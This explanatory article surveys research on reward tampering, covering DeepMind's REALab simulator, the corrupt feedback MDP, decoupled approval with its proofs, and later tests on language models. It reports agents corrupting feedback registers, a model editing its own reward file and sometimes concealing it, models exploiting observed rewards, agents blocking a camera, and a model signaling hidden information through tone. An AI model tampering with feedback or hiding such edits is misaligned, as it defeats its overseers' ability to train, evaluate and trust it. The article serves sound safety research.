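# REALab and the embedded perspective on reward tampering

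## The assumption that an agent cannot touch its own feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other point in the game. Nobody tells the agent which moves are good. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to get more reward over time.

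Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states S (the ways the world can be), a set of actions A, a distribution p over starting states, and a transition function f, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function r assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A reward that comes k steps from now is weighted by γᵏ, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. The agent aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards.

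This description doesn't cover how the reward gets from the function r to the agent. In November 2020, six researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, addressed that gap in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). They asked how to design an agent that pursues its designers' objective when the agent can influence every channel they might use to describe that objective. To study the question, they built a simulated 3D world, also called REALab.

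### Tampering and reward gaming

Kumar and colleagues use the word *feedback* for any information that guides an agent's learning, such as rewards, demonstrations of good behavior or a supervisor's approval. Standard reinforcement learning makes two assumptions about feedback. The secure feedback assumption is that the agent's actions cannot alter the feedback it receives, so the reward it observes always equals the true reward, which measures how well it does the intended task. The accurate feedback assumption is that the feedback the designer supplies represents what the designer wants.

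Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If the feedback is inaccurate, an agent can score well on a badly designed reward without interfering with the process that delivers it, which is called reward gaming. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing agent that circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race even though the score counter worked as built. If the feedback is insecure, the agent can interfere with the process that produces or carries it and then pursue the altered objective, which is called tampering. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

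The distinction between accurate and secure feedback comes from earlier work, particularly Everitt and Hutter's *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They write that an agent normally changes the world to match its objective, whereas a tampering agent changes the objective to match the world. Kumar and colleagues adopt this distinction. They assume that feedback is accurate and relax only the assumption that it is secure.

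It can be hard to decide whether an agent has tampered with its feedback. Kumar and colleagues' running example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. Suppose the assistant steers the user towards addictive games. A hooked user's preferences are easier to predict, and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up. The rating form hasn't changed, and the user fills it in honestly. This counts as tampering because Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the user's idealized preferences *prior to any manipulation*. By that standard, the later ratings are wrong because the assistant has changed the user's preferences. If the standard were instead what the user wants at each moment, the ratings would not be corrupt. The designer therefore has to decide which preferences count before using the definition to identify tampering.

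The same story would be an example of gaming if the designer had rewarded user engagement from the start as an easily measured proxy for usefulness. Clickbait would then have scored well without changing anyone's preferences.

The distinction is clearer for an AI economist, an agent that manages an economy and whose reward aggregates the unemployment rate, inflation, GDP, the Gini index of inequality and other indicators. Any such list leaves something out, and an agent that sacrifices whatever is missing is gaming its reward. Kumar and colleagues grant this in a footnote and set it aside. Even if the list were perfect, the agent might still discover ways to influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while just as many people are out of work, or accounting changes that raise measured GDP without any extra production. Improving the list would not help, because the problem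 is in how the numbers are produced.

In a third example, an AI that runs most of a trading firm finds subtle ways to change the function that computes the firm's net profit. The firm could reliably detect this by selling everything and counting the cash. If it believes it owns $1 million in assets but can raise only $10, it has found the corruption. But regular liquidation is expensive, so the firm loses a great deal before anyone checks. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering especially where feedback depends on a large system that people can inspect only through imperfect tools.

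### Why feedback is often within an agent's reach

The argument against assuming that feedback is secure starts from the premise that an agent and the process that scores it are parts of one causally connected physical world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with a person playing a video game, who acts on the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen. An agent inside the world it is trying to change has no such well-defined channels for input and output. The standard MDP, in which reward arrives from outside, fits the player but not a personal assistant whose ratings come from a person who spends the day reading what the assistant writes.

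An agent may share a causal world with things it cannot reach, such as a sealed machine in another building. The next premise, that agents can often influence their feedback, is therefore empirical, and it is strongest where the feedback comes from people. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed that recommendation algorithms can significantly shift how much users say they enjoy films and jokes. They acknowledge that effects are not always large. On political polarization, probably the most studied case, they report that most large experiments up to 2020 found that recommendation algorithms played a fairly mild part, with effects in both directions.

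Kumar and colleagues accept that careful design may in some cases satisfy the secure feedback assumption. They regard feedback in many deployments of the time as secure because simulators keep the reward channel apart from the simulated world, and robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically away from the machines that calculate its rewards. They also accept that an agent may have little or no opportunity to tamper in offline learning, where it learns only from data collected before it began to act.

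They claim that these defenses will tend to fail where people supervise a system while it operates. Isolation is hard there because the agent has to interact with its supervisors. Offline learning helps less than it seems to, because they expect realistic deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, so each new round of data comes from a world in which the agent has already acted. Everitt and Hutter also do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. These are all predictions rather than measured results, though the point about supervisors is hard to dispute, because people cannot judge an agent's work without encountering it.

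Besides the agent's influence over its feedback, the argument requires that some alteration earn a higher score than doing the task, because disturbing a sensor can lower a score as easily as raise it. Such an alteration will often exist, since honest reward is limited by what the task offers and a corrupted reward may have no such limit. How long the alteration lasts also matters. Replacing a ratings system with one that always returns the maximum raises the observed score far more than nudging a user's average upwards for a day. Kumar and colleagues note that designers may also find such large, lasting changes easier to block in advance.

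The learning algorithm uses only the observed feedback, and it strengthens behavior that led to high values. If altering the feedback produces higher values than doing the task, training pushes the policy towards altering it.

This incentive does not guarantee that an agent will tamper. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper published by the same six researchers on the same day, points out that tampering also depends on an agent's capability. An agent has to come across a way of tampering before training can reinforce it. The likelihood of this depends partly on the size of the agent's actions. An agent that sends commands to individual motors may need a long and improbable sequence of them, while one that issues broad instructions to other software may need only a single action. It also depends on how closely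 the feedback is tied to the task. A robot that moves inanimate objects can do its work without affecting its supervisor much, which is harder for a system whose task is to talk to the supervisor.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues distinguish two roles that reward plays in an MDP. It is the standard by which people evaluate how well a policy performs the task, and it is the feedback from which the agent learns. In an ordinary simulator one number serves both roles, so nobody needs to tell them apart. Once an agent can alter its feedback, the two can differ, because its actions can disturb the physical process that produces the training signal but cannot change the standard of evaluation, which belongs to the task. This distinction answers a common objection that nothing has gone wrong when an agent tampers with its feedback, since it only maximized the reward it was given. When they shared drafts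 of the two papers on the forum LessWrong, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues wrote that they hoped to clear up why this objection typically assumes the wrong framing.

The objection therefore holds for the observed feedback but not for the true reward. The learning algorithm succeeded as measured by the observed feedback, but the designer still has an agent that does not do the job. This leaves a design question, since the designer could have chosen different feedback or a different way of learning from it.

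### The corrupt feedback MDP

Kumar and colleagues formalize this separation in the corrupt feedback MDP (CFMDP) by splitting the design work between two roles. The environment designer sets the task, including the true reward function r. The agent designer knows r and tries to produce an agent that earns a high return under it. The agent never sees r, so it learns from a feedback function δ that the agent designer chooses. This function may be a copy of r, but the copy has to run somewhere in the world, and the agent may be able to interfere with its output.

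One time step t goes as follows.

1. In state Sₜ the agent takes an action Aₜ and submits a query Kₜ, which specifies what it is asking about.
2. The feedback provider, a person or a program, replies with the true feedback Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The world moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁, which depends on the action.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), where c is the corruption function.

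The full model is the tuple (S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c), which adds a set D of possible feedback, a set K of possible queries, and c to an ordinary MDP. The tuple omits the feedback function δ because the agent designer chooses it, so it is not part of the environment. The function c does not take the action as an argument because an action corrupts feedback by bringing about a state in which c changes it, as when the assistant's recommendations leave the user in a different frame of mind. In this example, the state must include the user's mental condition and sources of information, and c captures the gap between the preferences the user reports and the idealized ones.

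Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent always asks about the action it takes, δ equals r, and c passes everything on unchanged. Removing only the last condition gives a standard agent in a world where its feedback is insecure.

Uesato and colleagues use the model to prove that such an agent can prefer corruption to the task. They consider an agent that picks, in each state, the action with the highest expected observed feedback on that one step. Let a\* be the best action in state s by the true feedback, and let a′ be a worse action that is more likely to lead to some state s′. Write Δ for the difference in probability. Suppose that in s′, and nowhere else, corruption adds an amount L to the feedback. The expected observed feedback for a′ then exceeds that for a\* by

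ΔL − [δ(s, a\*) − δ(s, a′)],

which is positive whenever L is greater than [δ(s, a\*) − δ(s, a′)] / Δ. If a′ is 2 points worse at the task, say, and raises the chance of reaching s′ by one tenth, any L above 20 makes it the agent's choice. A large enough corruption always wins. Whether a particular channel in the real world allows one that large is a separate matter, and the proof does not settle it.

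The CFMDP extends the corrupt reward MDP of Everitt and colleagues, in which a corruption function turns the true reward in each state directly into an observed one. The function returns the true reward where the sensor works properly, but in the robot's shower it maps every true reward to 1, the maximum. Everitt and colleagues used "corruption" for both gaming and tampering, so their model covers the boat race as well as the shower.

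They also proved that without some restriction on corruption, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. They measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than an optimal policy that knows which world it is in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward x, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − x, and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, and a policy that gets a lot of true reward in one gets little in the other. For example, a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes cannot know that the reward for cakes is the true one.

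Kumar and colleagues keep the corruption function but apply it to other kinds of feedback besides reward. Feedback can be a demonstration or advice on the long-term value of an action, so researchers can compare very different learning methods against one true reward. The agent can also ask about actions it does not take, and the remedy called decoupled approval relies on this. The agent designer provides the feedback function, so choosing the feedback is part of the solution, whereas the older model had only a reward that came with the environment.

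The impossibility result still applies to all of this. Proving that an agent will learn the task still requires first specifying what kinds of corruption can occur, and a CFMDP gives little help with that. Its states have no internal structure, so the modeler must write the corruption function c by hand and try to keep it realistic. The model also applies corruption only to the feedback provider's output and assumes that the provider sees the state and the query correctly. It would have to be extended to cover an AI economist that doctors the statistics before its supervisors read them. Partly for these reasons, Kumar and colleagues use the simulated world as their main model, because its feedback is stored in movable objects called registers and the physics of the simulation determines how an agent can corrupt it.

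## How REALab puts feedback inside the world, and how good a test it is

In REALab, the agent controls an avatar that walks around 3D rooms collecting apples. These tasks are conventional, but Kumar and colleagues put the components that produce feedback in the same rooms, whereas an ordinary simulator has a separate reward channel. Feedback providers work out the feedback and write it to the movable registers, and meters turn the physical state of the world into numbers. An agent that asks about particular actions also submits its questions through a register, so it may disturb the question as well as the answer.

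The agent sees the room from the avatar's viewpoint and receives the current values of its registers. It cannot read the true reward or the value that a provider meant to write, both of which the researchers use to judge how the agent did.

### The two-block register

The register in the experiments has two blocks, a base and an offset, and its value is the distance from the base to the offset. To write 3 when the base is at 0, the provider puts the offset block at 3, which gives a reading of 3 − 0 = 3.

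If the agent pushes the offset block 5 units further, to 8, the reading becomes 8. This error affects only one reading, because the provider moves the offset block again when it writes the next value, but the provider does not reset the base. If the agent instead pushes the base 5 units in the other direction, to −5, a value of 3 gives a reading of 3 − (−5) = 8, and a later value of 0 gives 5. Every reading is 5 too high until something moves the base again. An agent that adds up its rewards therefore gains 5 extra points on each of those steps from a single push, while a small apple is worth 1 point.

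Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by the gap between the value written to a register and the value read from it. If nothing disturbs the register, the gap is zero apart from small noise in the simulated physics. In the companion paper, Uesato and colleagues count how many episodes, or runs of the task, involve tampering, which they define as a gap above 10 at any point in the episode.

The count does not distinguish deliberate interference from accident. An avatar that bumps into a block on its way to an apple can produce the same gap as one that crosses the room to fetch the block. Even the non-embedded agent, which learned from true rewards and had nothing to gain from the registers, tampered by this measure in 6% of episodes on one task. The count can also miss real corruption. The push of 5 in the example stays below the threshold, however many points it adds over an episode. If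 an agent misleads the provider into writing a wrong value, the register passes that value on correctly and the gap is zero. The count is therefore most useful alongside the true return, which falls if the agent neglects the task.

### What three kinds of agent did

Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 is behind a locked door, which opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

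The agent that learned from rewards in the standard way carried the registers around and ignored the apples. Another agent learned from value advice, an estimate of the total future reward that an action leads to. Because this advice already accounts for the future, the agent only has to choose the action with the best advice at each step. It tampered only when a register was within reach. This is expected of an agent that gives no weight to later readings, since it has no reason to cross the room to a register, but moving a nearby one can raise the next reading.

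The third agent learned by imitating a demonstrator, and it did not tamper. A demonstration shows the agent which action to copy but includes no score, so corrupting it does not strengthen the behavior that caused the corruption.

Imitators could still do badly. Uesato and colleagues trained two on demonstrations sent through registers. For the offline imitator, the demonstrator chose every action during training. The other used a method called DAgger, in which the agent chose 90% of the actions itself while learning to match what the demonstrator would have done. With secure demonstrations, both reached an average return of 14.0 on Unlock Door. With demonstrations sent through registers, the DAgger agent got roughly half that return and the offline imitator roughly a quarter.

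Uesato and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the design of the registers. The provider writes the demonstrator's action as a whole number, and random movements often knock a register out of place for the rest of an episode. If action 2 then arrives as action 7, the agent learns to copy the wrong action. The same shift does much less harm to an agent that compares scores, because it raises all the scores equally. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the offline imitator lost more, given that the demonstrator was moving its avatar throughout training.

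### A "valid but incomplete unit test"

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". A unit test checks one small part of a program in isolation. A failure should mean that something is wrong, but a program can pass the test and still have faults elsewhere.

The reward learner on Unlock Door is good evidence for the first half of the description. A similar agent with access to the true rewards learned to collect the apples, so the difference lay in the feedback rather than the difficulty of the task. The learning algorithm isn't specific to blocks, so a designer who wants to use it where people supply the feedback needs some reason to expect a different outcome. One such reason is that tampering would be harder for an agent to discover there, but this reason gets weaker as agents become more capable.

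The imitation results complicate this a little. If Uesato and colleagues are right about the registers, an agent can fail in REALab because of how the platform encodes numbers. A designer should worry about an agent that tries to tamper with the registers, but a low return without that behavior may be due more to the platform than to the agent.

A pass proves much less, because the agent may never have discovered what moving the registers does. Kumar and colleagues partly addressed this by placing registers by hand so that agents would find a way to tamper. This makes a pass more informative, because the agent had the opportunity, but the rate of tampering in REALab therefore cannot be used to estimate how often tampering would happen in practice.

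The registers are also unconnected to the tasks. An avatar can collect every apple without touching a register, whereas a personal assistant cannot do its job without affecting the user who rates it. Each register is a pair of blocks that holds only one number, while an assistant and its user exchange language, which offers many more ways to mislead. REALab's agents are only partly embedded, because their learning algorithms run outside the simulation. An agent can alter the feedback it learns from but not the program that does the learning. Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agency treats the agent's own mind as part of the world.

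When Kumar and colleagues shared their drafts on LessWrong, one commenter thought that giving up direct access to the true reward could produce many desirable behaviors, but was nervous about relying on a "handwritten model" of what reliable feedback is. That worry applies to the tampering measure. The physics determines what happens when an avatar kicks a block, but the researchers decided that the value written counts as uncorrupted. That is reasonable for blocks, but with a person there may be no point at which feedback is uncorrupted, because the assistant may have influenced the user long before the user writes down a rating.

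Outside researchers have had little chance to test any of this. The same forum post calls REALab "our internal platform", and Kumar and colleagues built it on a simulator that was also internal. There is no sign that DeepMind ever released REALab or that anyone else has used it. By contrast, DeepMind (2016) made DeepMind Lab, an earlier 3D environment, open source so that other researchers could work with it.

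### Tampering tests on language models

Later tests have often used language models, which can affect their feedback without simulated blocks. A model that writes code may be able to edit the files and tests used to score it, and a model that answers questions produces the text that its raters compare.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early experiment with files. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. It then gave the model access to a version of its own training code, which the model had not encountered in training. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. When Anthropic trained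 the sycophancy away, tampering became much rarer but did not disappear.

Anthropic cautioned that it had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. Readers of the published transcripts also objected that many of the counted samples were benign. The reward file always gave a score of −10, and the model often took this for a bug, said it would fix it, and told the user afterwards. One reader classified 25 samples by hand and judged that 14 had a bad motive, but that only 6 were both clearly malign and concealed from the user. Anthropic's researchers replied that editing a reward file is objectionable when the task was only to count training steps, but they agreed that the paper should have discussed the benign cases. A count of edited files has the same weakness as REALab's count of disturbed registers, since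 neither shows why the change happened.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that the files the model edited in this experiment played no part in its actual training. The results therefore show that a habit of cheating carried over to a new situation. They don't show what happens when training reinforces successful tampering, as it did for the reward learner in REALab.

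*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid-based tasks from 2017, is closer in spirit to REALab because it separates the reward an agent observes from a hidden score for what the designer wants. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these tasks into text and tested four language models on them. One task, Tomato Watering, involves tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make them all look watered. The scores below are averages over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

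| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Estimated maximum | about 55 | about 15 |

Three of the models got more observed than hidden reward. For the two GPT models, Çağatan and Zhao call this consistent with exploiting the observations. But even GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of the available observed reward, so it was not exploiting the bucket very thoroughly.

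A more basic difficulty is that the prompts gave the models the grid, their identity in it and the available actions, but not the goal or the reward. Çağatan and Zhao left these out so that the models could not behave well just by recognizing a familiar test. As a result, a model that used the bucket may not have known it was supposed to water tomatoes.

Çağatan and Zhao checked how much the missing goal mattered, but only on a different task, Boat Race, and with one model. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction. The missing goal therefore explained much but not all of the failure on that task. They also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning and found that the gap between observed and hidden reward grew on two tasks, neither of them Tomato Watering. These training runs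 are evidence about gaming, whereas the tomato results show how models behave in an ambiguous situation without such training.

Hahm and colleagues studied feedback from raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of a model's responses. Their choices are used to train a reward model, which scores the language model's responses during training. Since the language model writes the responses that people compare, it can influence the reward model's training data without changing any files.

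To demonstrate this, Hahm and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to link the quality of its answers with an irrelevant habit. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. Another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human raters. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%.

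Training on these preferences with either of two standard methods, PPO or DPO, raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00. Generating 16 answers and keeping the highest-reward one raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The same selection method amplified habits such as promoting a brand or favoring the model's own continued existence. Replacing the reward model with independent ones that did not favor the word "AI" did not change the pattern, because the answers with the habit really were better. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the habit about equally good, the habit stopped spreading.

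They had deliberately built the link between habit and quality into the model, and they leave open whether it would arise in ordinary training. They also distinguish their result from reward tampering, since the model shapes its reward in a way that reinforces a habit, without aiming for a higher score. REALab's measure would not detect this, because the raters preferred the better answer and the learning algorithm received exactly that preference, so the value written and the value read were the same. The problem is that a comparison records which answer the raters preferred but not their reason for preferring it.

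Another question is whether a model can recognize that its feedback is corrupted. Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result depends on pairs of worlds that look identical to the agent, and one remedy they considered is to give the agent better information about the feedback channel. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) tested whether language models use such information. The test was a game in which one of two options earns a point each round and a source reports the results. If the reports flip after round 4, either the winning option has changed or the source has begun to report the opposite of the truth. Nik Khah then supplied a verified record of one round's true result beside the source's report, which is enough under the game's rules to tell which change occurred.

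The large models nearly always recognized a false source, with accuracies between 0.93 and 1.00, but were much worse at recognizing an accurate one. Qwen2.5-72B called an accurate source false 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. Llama-3.1-70B did so 26% and 48% of the time. Nik Khah's preregistered rules, read strictly, discount all of these figures except the 38%, partly because the models also made too many mistakes on the swapped-payout prompts when the prompt stated the answer. The 38% is harder to dismiss because Qwen made no mistakes on those histories when given the answer. Qwen's verdicts also depended on which round the record covered, which should not matter.

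The models had to reply with a single letter, so they might do better if they could reason through the evidence first. But even when the two Qwen models had correctly judged the source to be false, they still followed its report more than 80% of the time when a separate prompt asked which of two new options paid.

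## How decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper

Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval as a remedy in the companion paper. On each step, the agent chooses one action to carry out and separately chooses an action to ask the supervisor about. It learns only from the supervisor's score for the action it asked about. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the corruption affects the score of whichever action the agent asked about, so training does not systematically credit the action that caused it. This does not depend on the agent recognizing corrupted feedback.

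Decoupled approval had several precursors. Everitt and colleagues had noticed that an ordinary agent learns how good a state is only by being in it, so if a state inflates its own reward, the agent gets no evidence that the reward is wrong. In what they called decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can also learn about states it is not in. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action a supervisor would rate most highly. The supervisor can rate actions the agent has not taken. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues also called their method closely related to the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The oracle earns a reward only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system checks it, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

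### Approval and short-sighted learning

Approval feedback is a supervisor's score for a proposed action in the current state. The score accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so a step towards a distant apple can score well even though the avatar collects nothing on that step. The scores only have to rank the actions correctly. If the supervisor prefers action a₁ to a₂ in state s, then δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂). Value advice is harder to give, because the supervisor has to get the numbers right as well as their order.

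As with value advice, the agent can therefore pick the action with the highest score now and ignore later scores. This is myopic optimization, which in an ordinary learning algorithm means setting the discount γ to 0. Uesato and colleagues prove results about learning the policy that the supervisor approves of most. They assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough for that policy to also achieve the highest true return.

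Myopic optimization already removes one reason to tamper, which is that tampering now can bring more reward later. In *MONA*, a later Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in a small grid world. An agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the block going in. The agent can instead push a block in front of the camera first, then get both blocks into the hole and score twice. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon learned to obstruct the camera, but a fully myopic agent guided by approval did not.

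In a post about that work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight. A supervisor can consider the future when scoring an action, or the training algorithm can pass later rewards back to the earlier actions that led to them. Decoupled approval, like MONA, relies only on the supervisor's foresight.

That only works if approval is a judgment about the action, not a measurement of its outcome. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicted the correct decision in their artificial data. When they computed approval by having a frozen model make the loan decision and scoring the result, the summarizing model learned to signal nationality through its tone, even though the training was myopic. The frozen model's decisions came to depend on that signal.

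A myopic agent also has an incentive to tamper when a single action is enough to raise its score. If it asks for approval of the action it takes, it receives the raised score as approval of tampering. In REALab, Uesato and colleagues' ordinary approval agents tampered only when they came across a register while doing the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar limit for their method. Their agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it can still gain by manipulating the source of its current approval, for example by making a human rater expect good results.

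Uesato and colleagues think myopia may be sufficient to prevent tampering when every opportunity to tamper lies far from the route an agent takes to do the task well. They doubt this will hold for agents that issue broad instructions, since a single instruction may be enough to tamper.

### What the proofs assume about corruption

Because of Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result, any proof that an agent will learn the task has to assume some limit on the corruption. For example, if the register showed the same number whatever the supervisor wrote, the supervisor's approval would never reach the agent, and the agent would have nothing to learn from.

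Everitt and colleagues found that limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough for an ordinary agent. They constructed cases with at most two corrupt states in which the agent still does almost as badly as possible, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt. But with decoupled feedback, if at most q states are corrupt and the agent can check each state's reward from more than 2q states, most of its observations of each reward must be right.

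Uesato and colleagues instead restrict the form of the corruption. They assume that each state s has a fixed offset, written here as b(s), and that the corruption function adds it to the score whatever the agent asked about:

c(s, k, d) = d + b(s),

where k is the query and d is the true approval. They call this additive query-independent corruption. An example is a button that adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives next. Any number of states can have an offset, and the offsets can be large. The agent's action can also determine the offset, since it determines which state comes next. But the offset has to be the same for every query, a condition that Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings.

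Ordinary approval learning fails even under this restriction. Uesato and colleagues proved that a large enough corruption outweighs the task, and their proof used this kind of corruption, an amount L added in a single state.

### The policy-gradient version

If the supervisor scored each action before the agent carried it out, the action couldn't affect its own score, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait, because the supervisor can answer queries while the agent keeps acting.

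Uesato and colleagues apply the idea to two standard learning methods. The simpler version, decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG), adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. One step goes as follows.

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a and a query k independently from the same policy, π(· | s).
3. It carries out a, which moves the world to a new state s′, and receives the observed approval d̃ = δ(s, k) + b(s′).
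4. It changes its parameters by α d̃ ∇log π(k | s), where α is a small learning rate.

The gradient ∇log π(k | s), known as the score function, points in the direction that changes the parameters to make k more likely. High approval for k makes the agent more likely to choose it, both as a query and as an action. If the query k were the same sample as the action a, the procedure would be an ordinary policy gradient trained on approval, so decoupling only requires drawing a second sample.

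The proof that this removes the effect of corruption is short. The average change in the parameters is proportional to

E[d̃ ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because the next state s′ depends on a, and a is independent of k. The second factor in that product is zero. The probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so any increase in some of them is balanced by a decrease in others:

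E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σₖ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The corruption term disappears, leaving the average update the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval. In ordinary approval learning the query is the action, so s′ depends on k and the corruption term does not split into separate factors. The term then equals the gradient of the expected offset, which pushes the policy towards actions that raise the offset.

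This result holds on average, but a large offset can still push an individual update in the wrong direction. Heavy corruption therefore makes learning noisier without biasing it.

The proof doesn't require the supervisor to know anything about the corruption. Uesato and colleagues consider this an important advantage, because a supervisor who has to spot and penalize tampering may miss the methods that a more capable agent discovers. But decoupled approval does not discourage tampering. If the supervisor approves of an action for other reasons and it happens to disturb a register, the agent will still learn to take it.

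### Two meanings of "incentive"

Uesato and colleagues define incentives by what a learning algorithm does to a policy, so they don't have to assume that the agent has a goal. An algorithm has aligned update incentives if, in every state, the average update never lowers the policy's expected true approval. It has aligned convergence incentives if, with probability 1, its policy converges to one that the supervisor approves of most.

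The proof above shows that DA-PG's average update is the same as it would be without corruption. Uesato and colleagues use this to derive aligned update incentives for a simple kind of policy, a mixture of two fixed policies with one adjustable parameter setting the proportions. They do not prove in general that DA-PG reaches the best policy. It does so when expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, which rules out getting stuck at a lower peak, but this is rarely the case with neural networks.

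The convergence result is for the other version, decoupled approval Q-learning (DA-QL). Q-learning keeps a running estimate, Q(s, k), of the feedback for each action in each state. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. Uesato and colleagues prove that with DA-QL the difference between any two estimates in a state converges to the true difference in approval:

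Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′) → δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′).

The offsets may keep the estimates too high or too low, but their order becomes correct, which is all the agent needs to choose the best action. A counterpart of aligned update incentives also holds. If the supervisor prefers one action to another and the estimates do not yet rank the preferred action higher, the average update moves them towards the right order. The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action, so they do not cover Q-learning with a neural network.

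### An example with two actions

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a small world in which the agent has two actions. The right action has a true approval of 1 and leads to a state that adds no offset to the feedback. The corrupting action has a true approval of 0 and leads to a state that adds 10.

An ordinary approval learner receives approval of 1 for the right action and 0 + 10 = 10 for the corrupting one, so it learns to corrupt its feedback. If a decoupled learner carries out each action half the time, the corrupting action adds 10 to its feedback half the time, or 5 on average, whichever action it asks about. It receives an average of 6 for the right action and 5 for the corrupting one. If it carried out the corrupting action 90% of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9. The average for the right action is always higher by 1, which is the true difference in approval.

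### How a changing policy can bring the incentive back

It is therefore surprising that a simple form of DA-QL fails in the same world. When Uesato and colleagues sampled the query and the action independently but left Q-learning otherwise unchanged, the estimates favored the corrupting action on almost every step.

The problem is that the policy changes during training. The query and the action are independent on each step, but both come from the current policy, so the agent tends to ask about whichever action it also tends to take, whether that is the corrupting action or the right one. Over training, therefore, most queries about the corrupting action come when the feedback is corrupt, and most queries about the right action come when it is not. This is confounding, in which a common cause, here the policy, makes two things correlate although neither affects the other.

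For a simplified calculation of how large the effect can be, suppose that half the time the policy chooses the corrupting action with probability 0.9, and the other half it chooses the right action with probability 0.9.

| Average observed approval | Right action | Corrupting action |
|---|---|---|
| While the policy favors the corrupting action | 10 | 9 |
| While the policy favors the right action | 2 | 1 |
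| Over all queries about that action | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| With both periods weighted equally | 6 | 5 |

The right action has the higher average in each period but a much lower one overall, because nine tenths of the queries about it come in the period with little corruption. A learner that keeps one running average per action ends up with values close to those in the third row.

In the runs, the estimate for the right action rose slowly while the agent was mostly corrupting its feedback, because occasional queries about the right action also received the extra 10. Once that estimate exceeded the one for the corrupting action, the agent switched to the right action and the extra 10 disappeared. The estimate for the right action then dropped sharply, and the agent went back to the corrupting action.

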